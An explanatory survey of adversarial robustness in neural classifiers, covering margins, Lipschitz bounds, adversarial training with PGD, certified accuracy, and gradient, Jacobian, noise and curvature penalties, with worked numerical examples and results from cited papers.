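# Making classifiers less sensitive to small input changes: smoothness penalties, certified robustness and adversarial training, in images and in signals

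## Sensitivity, margin and distance to the decision boundary

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to the name of an animal, a heart recording to a diagnosis, or a stretch of radio signal to the scheme that encoded it. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and for many of these, someone who knows the network can compute a tiny change to an input that makes the network assign it to the wrong class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that looks the same to a person after the change, but that the network no longer labels "Panda".

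Designers can limit how much a network's outputs can change when its input changes slightly. They can penalise steep slopes during training, build the network from layers that cannot magnify differences, compute the range each layer's values can reach, or take a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Another approach is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has altered. Researchers developed most of these methods on images and later applied some to radio, audio and medical signals.

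The word "robust" is often used for several different properties. It can mean that a network's outputs change slowly as the input changes, that the nearest input with a different prediction is far away, or that someone has proved it is far away. A network whose outputs change very slowly can still change its prediction after a tiny perturbation, and a network can be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it.

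### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier of this kind gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses a score f whose sign is the prediction, so the boundary is the set of inputs where f = 0.

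A classifier's input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. A perturbation is a list of the same length that is added to the input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. These norms can rank two perturbations in opposite order. For example, a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, has 784 pixels. Raising every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms.

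The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size that an attack may use or a defender tests against. Together with a norm, it fixes a region around each input. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), illustrates this for an input of two numbers, where the region is a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. A robustness claim means little without both the norm and the budget. For signals, engineers usually state the perturbation's energy relative to the signal's, in decibels.

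Sensitivity has a local measure and a global one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all scores with respect to all input values, and it describes how the scores respond to a very small change at one particular input. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs, wherever they lie. Formally, it is the smallest L for which

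‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and z. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as a measure of the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small input changes.

### A linear classifier with numbers

For a linear classifier one can compute the distance to the boundary exactly. Take two input values, x₁ and x₂, and two classes with these scores:

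- class A: 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 10
- class B: −x₁ − x₂ + 5

At the input (3, 4), which belongs to class A, the scores are 8 and −2, so the margin is 10. For any input of class A, the margin is the difference between the two score formulas, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 15. Its gradient, the vector of its derivatives, is (3, 4) everywhere, with an ℓ2 norm of 5. Moving the input one unit in the direction that reduces the margin fastest therefore reduces it by 5, so the boundary is 10/5 = 2 units away. The nearest boundary point is (1.8, 2.4), where both scores equal 0.8.

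*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that for a linear classifier with two classes, the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. With more classes, the distance is the smallest of these ratios, calculated between the predicted class and each other class. The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. For example, if one class scores 10 below the predicted class and the gradient of that difference has norm 5, the boundary with that class is 2 units away. If another class scores 12 below and the gradient norm is 12, its boundary is only 1 unit away.

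Under the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor becomes the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. In the example that sum is 7, so the boundary is 10/7, or about 1.43, away. The difference between this sum and the ℓ2 norm grows with the number of inputs. If a linear classifier of MNIST digits had a margin gradient with 784 entries of size 0.1, the ℓ2 norm would be 2.8 and the sum 78.4. A margin of 10 would then disappear if every pixel moved by about 0.13 in the direction that reduces the margin. This accumulation of small changes helps to explain why simple models are vulnerable too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people often treated adversarial examples as a flaw of deep networks in particular, although linear classifiers have the same problem.

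A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives only an approximate distance to the boundary. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current input, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. It is not guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point. On GoogLeNet, an image network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, DeepFool found perturbations whose average ℓ2 norm was 0.19% of the image's own norm. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave an estimate of 4.7% on the same network. The boundary was the same for both methods, so the larger estimate resulted from a poor search. The distance found by any successful attack is an upper bound on the true distance.

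### Why flat outputs are not enough

Now multiply both scores in the linear example by 0.01.

| At the input (3, 4) | Original scores | Scores × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of class A | 8 | 0.08 |
| Score of class B | −2 | −0.02 |
| Margin | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient norm of the margin | 5 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 0.01 makes them a hundred times less sensitive to the input, but it does not move the decision boundary, because tied scores stay tied. An attacker still needs exactly the same perturbation to change the predicted class.

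Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, apply this argument to neural networks in general. The feed-forward networks they consider all have a finite Lipschitz constant L, even if its value is unknown. Dividing all scores by L produces a network whose constant is at most 1, with the same boundary, accuracy and resistance to attack. A limit on the Lipschitz constant therefore restricts the slope of the scores but not the shape of the boundary. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with a constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels, which requires a very irregular boundary.

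A prediction's robustness depends on the ratio of margin to sensitivity, so neither a large margin nor a gentle slope is enough by itself. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a standard network may have a much larger margin at an input than a bounded one, yet a far smaller change to the input can eliminate it. When the designer knows the Lipschitz constant L, the margin and L together give a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

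Rescaling a network's scores does not affect its true robustness, but it can distort measurements of it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the adversarial examples unchanged but changes cross-entropy, the usual training loss. This loss depends on probabilities computed from the scores. A large constant can make the correct class lead by so much that its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow.

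Gradient-based attacks can fail even when the decision boundary is near, because the network's gradients have become uninformative. This is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a clear case on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack that used the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under an ensemble of four different attacks. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made a standard gradient attack on it far more effective.

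### Stable and useless

There is one classifier that no perturbation can fool. It returns the same class for every input, so it has no decision boundary at all, and it is useless. Robustness therefore has to count together with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues do this by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified within the budget, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

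The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tension between accuracy and robustness with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the correct label alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has a natural error of zero, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%, lower than that of the perfectly accurate classifier.

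The example depends on strips that touch and are no wider than the budget. If a gap of more than 2ε separates the classes, a boundary down the middle of the gap leaves every input more than ε away, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Béthune and colleagues prove that some network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 classifies such separated classes without error, and cite empirical studies that found the classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to be separated. This shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples will find it.

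### The discovery of adversarial examples

Work on the problem began in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017; first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied programs that detect malware in PDF files. Their attacker starts from a malicious file and lowers the detector's score by gradient descent, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. The attacker keeps lowering the score after the file crosses the decision boundary, because a small change to the detector's threshold would catch a file that had only just crossed. The method worked on neural networks and support vector machines. It also worked when the attacker did not have the detector itself and instead attacked a substitute trained on similar data.

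In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also from 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in image networks and introduced the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. Tests with random noise therefore reveal little about the worst case.

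Szegedy and colleagues already connected the problem with Lipschitz constants. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. For AlexNet, an ImageNet network, they calculated upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers with trained weights, whose product is roughly 790,000. They warned that these are only upper bounds, so a large one does not prove that adversarial examples exist. They also wrote that small bounds guarantee that none can appear, but the rescaling argument shows that this holds only where the margin is large enough compared with the bound.

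Their experiments also gave an early sign that making a classifier less sensitive can make it less accurate. They trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. As the penalty increased, the average distortion needed to get every training image misclassified rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14, while the error on ordinary test images rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%. Shrinking all the weights by a common factor would have left the distances to the boundary unchanged, so the penalty must have altered the boundary, and the classifier moved somewhat closer to one that gives every input the same label.

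### Adversarial training

If a network fails on perturbed inputs, an obvious remedy is to train it on them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network, but the search for adversarial examples was too expensive to repeat throughout training on a larger scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, as a min-max problem:

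minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, x an input, y its correct label, S the set of perturbations within the budget, and E the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

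To solve the inner problem approximately, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
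5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The training algorithm then updates the weights on the perturbed input as if it were an ordinary training example.

Solving the inner problem exactly would give a guarantee, since a low loss at the worst perturbation means a low loss at all of them. PGD gives no such guarantee, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks as the input varies, and following the gradient leads to one of them, not necessarily the highest. The loss at the perturbation PGD finds is therefore at most the worst-case loss. As Brau and colleagues put it, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss can stay high even as this bound falls.

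Mądry and colleagues found evidence that the gap is small in practice. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the peaks it reached had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist, but argued that gradient-based attacks would have trouble finding them.

Later tests mostly supported adversarial training. When Croce and Hein ran their ensemble of attacks on 49 published defences, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in 48 cases, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the strongest defences in the comparison were variations on adversarial training. These defences did well against known attacks, but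 the tests don't prove that they would resist stronger ones.

### Measuring robust accuracy from both sides

A classifier's true robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. For a single input, Li and colleagues formulate the question as minimising the correct class's score minus a rival's score over all inputs within the budget. If this worst-case margin is positive for every rival, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. The exact problem is NP-complete for common types of network, which in practice means that no known method solves it reliably for large networks. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below.

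Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried. Trying another attack can lower this figure but cannot raise it, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Proofs approach it from below. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, presented what they describe as the first formal lower bounds, specific to each input, on the change that an attacker needs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. An input without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the proof method may be too crude to show that it is safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound, and for the same network, test set, norm and budget:

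certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

For randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, the lower bound holds only with a stated high probability.

Croce and Hein report results for an MNIST network that other researchers had trained to make proofs possible. Without any attack, the network classified 98.38% of the test images correctly. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the original paper had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, and Croce and Hein's stronger ensemble of attacks reduced this to 93.96%. A proof guaranteed correct classification within the same budget for 93.32% of the images. The attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and the proof gives a lower bound, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, leaving only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Such a narrow gap is unusual, and many defences have no proven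 lower bound.

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is wrong at some input, a certificate there guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the surrounding region. A classifier that always predicts the same class has an unlimited certified radius at every input. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly classified inputs, but this requires labels, which exist only for test data. A doctor who receives an automated diagnosis with a large certified radius can conclude that no small disturbance of the recording would have changed it, but would still have to find out whether it is right.

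## Penalising gradients and curvature during training

A designer can make a network less sensitive to small input changes without altering its architecture by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the network's sensitivity. A coefficient, usually written λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. Training then searches for weights that classify the data well and keep the outputs steady around each training input. Many of these penalties take less computation than adversarial training because they need little or no search for perturbations. They make the network flatter near the data but do not guarantee that it is robust there.

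### The worst case as a gradient norm

Adversarial training tries to minimise the highest loss within the budget, which is hard to find exactly. If the budget is small enough for the loss to be almost linear around the input, the highest loss has a simple formula. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x and ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient with respect to the input. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x)

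The attacker wants the product δ · ∇ℓ(x) to be as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each entry of δ can be as large as ε, so the best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative. The product is then ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the product is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. In general, the factor beside ε is the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖·‖*, which is the largest product that a perturbation of norm 1 can achieve. Therefore

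max over δ of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖*

If the loss gradient is (0.3, −0.4) and the perturbation budget is 0.1, the loss can rise by about 0.07 under ℓ∞ and 0.05 under ℓ2. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (2018), Finlay, Calder and colleagues use the same first-order expansion to estimate the distance to a misclassification, dividing the rise in loss needed for an error by the norm of the gradient. DeepFool similarly divides the margin by its slope.

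Under a linear approximation of the loss, the ℓ∞ perturbation that increases the loss most is the one the fast gradient sign method produces. Training on inputs perturbed this way is called one-step adversarial training. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, prove that this training is equivalent to adding ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* to the ordinary loss, up to terms of order ε².

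The ε² terms can matter a great deal. A network can lower its loss at the one-step perturbation by curving its loss surface so sharply that the gradient at x no longer points towards nearby inputs with high loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, observed this on ImageNet. After 57 passes through the training data, a network trained on one-step attacks had 52% accuracy against such attacks but only 9.78% against 100-step PGD. A network they trained with an explicit gradient penalty did not collapse in this way.

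### Penalising the gradient of the loss

The input-gradient penalty replaces the ordinary loss with

ℓ(x) + λ ‖∇ℓ(x)‖*

or with a version that squares the norm. The squared version corresponds to an attacker who may use a perturbation v of any size but pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2c) for it. In the linear approximation, this attacker's best result, after subtracting the cost, is a gain of (c/2) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖*².

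Reducing the penalty during training requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun introduced the standard technique, double backpropagation, in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) reported that it slightly more than doubled the training time per batch and gave at least as much robustness as adversarial training. Later experiments comparing it with multi-step adversarial training were less favourable.

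Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid double backpropagation. They compute the gradient's direction d, take a step of length h along it, and penalise

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

while treating d as a constant. This takes two ordinary backward passes. On CIFAR-10 they trained a penalised network in about 5 hours, compared with 12 for adversarial training with seven steps. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, their attacks caused errors on 58.69% of images for the penalised network and 46.02% for the adversarially trained one. Without any attack, the penalised network made fewer errors, 9.02% against 16.33%.

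Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced part of the method's poor record to the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. The input gradient of a ReLU network therefore jumps too, and gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a penalty on it. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the same penalty and different activations, and attacked it at 4/255 with Croce and Hein's ensemble. Accuracy under attack was 6.82% with ReLU and 30.00% with GeLU, a smooth alternative. With adversarial training, the activation made little difference, and accuracy was 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GeLU.

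On a larger ImageNet network with smooth activations, the penalty gave 51.58% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. The penalty needed five passes through the network per batch, while adversarial training needed eight. A heavier penalty raised accuracy under attack to 52.48% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) recommends using smoother activation functions, rather than an explicit penalty, to stabilise the maps that show which pixels a prediction depends on.

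Gradient size does not fully explain robustness. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not constrain the size, but rewarded the network for gradients that follow the edges in the image. That network kept 35.02% accuracy under the same attack, compared with zero for ordinary training.

### Penalising the Jacobian

A loss gradient can be small for an unhelpful reason. For cross-entropy, the chain rule gives

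∇ℓ(x) = Jᵀ(p − y)

where J is the Jacobian of the scores, p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, p − y is almost zero, and so is the loss gradient, even if the scores are very steep. A Jacobian penalty avoids this by acting on the scores directly. It usually adds λ ‖J‖²_F to the loss, where ‖J‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries.

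Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Random projections reduce this to one. In the linear classifier from the previous section, the scores have gradients (2, 3) and (−1, −1), so the sum of squared entries is 15. The projection method gives each score a random sign, adds the signed scores and computes a single gradient of the total. If the signs agree, this gradient is (1, 2) or its opposite, with a squared length of 5. If they differ, it is (3, 4) or its opposite, with a squared length of 25. The average is 15, so over many training steps the estimate gives the right penalty.

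*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) draws random directions from a sphere instead of using random signs. It reports a negligible difference between networks trained with the exact norm and those trained with a single random direction. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) also finds no disadvantage to estimating the norm, and reports somewhat better results from penalising the gradients of scores than those of probabilities.

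The random signs are essential because without them the gradients of different outputs can cancel. *ROAD* (2026) considers a critic network with many outputs, used to train a generative model, and shows that a penalty on the gradient of the average output can miss the steepness of every individual output. For example, if two outputs have gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4), their average has zero gradient although each output is steep.

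Dividing all scores by 100 reduces the Jacobian penalty by a factor of 10,000 without moving the decision boundary. The ordinary loss discourages this because shrinking the scores of a correct prediction also shrinks its margin, which raises the loss. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) makes a related point for networks whose scores around an input have the form Jx + b. If the network must reach a certain margin and weight decay keeps b small, the margin has to come from J, so the Jacobian cannot shrink to zero. Together, the loss and the penalty reward a large margin relative to the slope, and this ratio determines the distance to the boundary.

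Recent work has changed both the norm and how it is computed. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises only the class score that changes fastest with the input, instead of the sum over all scores. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, this improved ordinary accuracy and accuracy under one-step and PGD attacks. Updating the penalty once every few steps kept most of the benefit with almost no extra computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) builds its penalty from a compact approximation of the network. With standard settings, it improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1–2%.

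### The Jacobian penalty as an approximate bound

In December 2024 the Jacobian penalty received a theoretical link to adversarial training. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, start from the linear approximation, in which an ℓ2 attack raises the loss by at most ε ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂. By the chain rule, this is at most εK ‖J‖_F, where K is the largest factor by which the loss can magnify a change in the scores. For cross-entropy K is at most √2. Since any number a satisfies a ≤ ½ + ½a², it follows that

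worst-case loss ≲ ℓ(x) + ε/2 + (ε/2) K² ‖J‖²_F

For ℓ∞ attacks they derive a similar bound with the sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries.

The bound is approximate because it ignores the curvature of the loss. Wu and Li multiply the penalty by a factor λ, since the full penalty may be too strong, and in their experiments λ was never above 0.2. The loss they minimised was therefore not an upper bound even within the linear approximation. In the training runs they plotted, it still always stayed above the loss that PGD reached.

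They also bound the difference between the penalised loss on training data and on new data. With high probability, the difference is at most a term that shrinks as the Jacobian norm shrinks and grows with √(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. This supports the idea that a small Jacobian helps a network to generalise, but the bound is far too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee. Their test network has more than 100,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 images, so √(P/n) alone is above 10, and the bound has other large factors too.

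The experiment used those 1,000 MNIST images for training and all 10,000 test images. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 69.2% to 87.6%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 88.7%. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 89.5% to about 93%, so there was no trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy with this few training examples. However, the test was easy, because the only attack was PGD with 20 steps and the ℓ∞ budget was a tenth of the 0.3 that is usual on MNIST. The experiment also didn't include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

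### Noise as a smoothness penalty

Adding random noise to training inputs is much older than adversarial training and needs no gradient with respect to the input. It still acts as a smoothness penalty. Let η be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every entry. In a second-order Taylor expansion of ℓ(x + η), the first-order term averages to zero, because positive and negative noise cancel out. The products of different entries also average to zero, which leaves

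average of ℓ(x + η) ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ²)

For a squared-error loss, ½‖f(x) − y‖², the sum of second derivatives is ‖J‖²_F plus a term proportional to the prediction error f(x) − y. Once the network fits its training data, the error is close to zero, leaving a Jacobian penalty of weight σ²/2. Bishop established this connection between training with noise and penalising the Jacobian in 1995. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) points out that the equivalence is exact for linear models. The Jacobian of a linear model is its weight matrix, so training it with noise is the same as penalising large weights.

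With cross-entropy, the corresponding term weights the Jacobian by the predicted probabilities and shrinks as the network becomes confident. Noise also has the limitation of penalising the average sensitivity over all directions, when an attacker needs only one sensitive direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so one very steep direction may contribute little to that average.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) adds a Gaussian-noise penalty to ℓ2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which were not used in training, rose from 7.57% to as much as 16.94%, while accuracy on clean images changed little. The share of images classified correctly under all the types of attack tested stayed below 2%.

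### Comparing clean and perturbed predictions

A consistency penalty compares the network's predictions on an input and on a perturbed copy, and penalises the difference. In virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced, the penalty is

max over r of D(p(x), p(x + r))

where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, D measures the difference between two such lists, and r is a perturbation of limited size. The correct label does not appear, so the method can also learn from unlabelled data.

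The method uses the second derivatives of D to find r, because D has its minimum value of zero at r = 0, where its gradient is also zero. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that the best direction is the dominant eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives, and that power iteration finds it quickly. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix, and the part along the direction of greatest curvature grows fastest. Miyato and colleagues needed at most two pairs of forward and backward passes to approximate the gradient of the penalty.

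TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their split of robust error into natural and boundary error, combines both kinds of term:

ℓ(x) + β × max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

In TRADES, the ordinary loss is meant to reduce the natural error, and the second term is meant to reduce the boundary error. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, and β sets the balance between the two terms. TRADES searches for δ with several PGD steps, so it takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

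Other versions change how the difference between outputs is measured. *SORA* (2026) describes nuclear-norm adversarial training, which penalises the sum of the singular values of the matrix of differences between outputs on clean and one-step perturbed inputs. The penalty weight that works for about ten classes makes training collapse on data with more classes, so *SORA* uses a quarter of that weight for such data. *RegMix* (2025) argues against using a single squared-error term for two output targets at once, and adds constraints on the probability distributions.

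As with the Jacobian penalty, only the ordinary loss keeps training away from a constant output, which would bring a consistency penalty to zero.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Two popular techniques flatten a network's outputs without using perturbations or gradients with respect to the input. Label smoothing changes the training targets. With ten classes, for example, the target might be 0.91 instead of 1 for the correct class and 0.01 instead of 0 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and a larger margin increases the loss. Logit squeezing adds a penalty on the squared size of the scores, also called logits.

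Rescaling a network's scores can satisfy both label smoothing and logit squeezing without moving the decision boundary. Suppose that the correct score leads every other score by 45 at each training input. Dividing all scores by 10 brings the network almost exactly to the optimum for label smoothing and cuts the logit-squeezing penalty by a factor of 100. Finlay and Oberman describe the same problem with a high softmax temperature, which divides the scores by a constant before the network turns them into probabilities.

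In practice, training does more than rescale the classifier's scores, so either technique may also shift the decision boundary. However, smaller scores or lower confidence are not evidence that the boundary has shifted.

### Gradient masking

The main objection to gradient penalties is that a derivative describes a function at a single point. A small gradient at a training point does not prevent the function from changing sharply a short distance away.

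Consider a classifier with one input value and a correctly classified input at x = 0. Its margin is 1 for every x up to 0.05, falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 0.06, and stays there. The gradient at 0 is zero, so a gradient penalty there is also zero, and a gradient attack that starts at 0 has no direction to follow. Yet the decision boundary is only 0.055 away. If the attacker's budget is 0.1, a point chosen uniformly at random between −0.1 and 0.1 has a 22.5% chance of being misclassified. This is a simple example of gradient masking, and it would still occur if the two corners in the margin function were rounded off.

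Finlay and Oberman state what a small gradient leaves out. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within distance ε, and let ℓ₀ be a value such that any loss below it means a correct prediction. No perturbation smaller than ε can cause an error if

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* ≥ ε

A robust network therefore needs a low loss, a small gradient and a small ω. For real networks, Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω from samples, and the estimates were sometimes too low. For one penalised CIFAR-10 network, the formula gave an upper bound of 55.30% on the error rate for perturbations of size 8/255, but their attacks caused errors on 58.69% of images.

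Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues examined whether their penalised network was flat only at the clean images. Its gradient and curvature there were almost the same as those of the adversarially trained network, but rose faster along the path towards an adversarial example. The researchers suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to the clean images, which would explain why it was less robust despite looking equally smooth there.

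Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, propose measuring sensitivity at every distance between inputs instead of using a single slope. Their modulus of continuity is the largest change in output between any two inputs at most a distance t apart, as a function of t. They estimate it from pairs of data points, so the estimate provides no information at distances shorter than the gap between the closest pair, and adversarial perturbations are often that small.

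Testers can check for gradient masking by attacking the network without using its gradients. Random guessing is enough in the one-dimensional example, but inputs with thousands of values need more efficient methods. One is SPSA, which estimates slopes from differences in the loss between separate points. If such an attack beats PGD, the gradients were misleading. Testers can also craft perturbations on a different network and try them on this one, increase the number of attack steps, change the attacker's loss function, or raise the perturbation budget to a level where accuracy should fall to zero.

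The penalised ImageNet network passed these checks. It kept 63.59% accuracy under perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained network, compared with about 54% under PGD run on the network itself. Doubling the number of steps for most attacks in the ensemble raised their success rate by only 0.02%.

Gradient masking can also arise without a gradient penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resisted ℓ2 gradient attacks much better than ordinary classifiers did. Under ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the signs of the gradient, the advantage never exceeded 4 percentage points. Most of the apparent robustness came from gradients that were hard for the attacks to follow.

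### Penalising curvature

Training can penalise curvature when the loss bends away from its linear approximation. Suppose that the loss must rise by 1 to change the prediction, and that its slope at the input is 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker must move the input by 1. If the second derivative is 4, moving it by 0.5 is enough, since 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 1. With a slope of zero and a second derivative of 200, the distance is only 0.1, even though a gradient penalty would be zero at that input.

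Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, they reproduced it without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

which measures how much the gradient changes over a step of length h. The direction z follows the signs of the gradient, because curvature tends to be high there. CURE needs two backward passes, whereas a strong adversary needs around ten.

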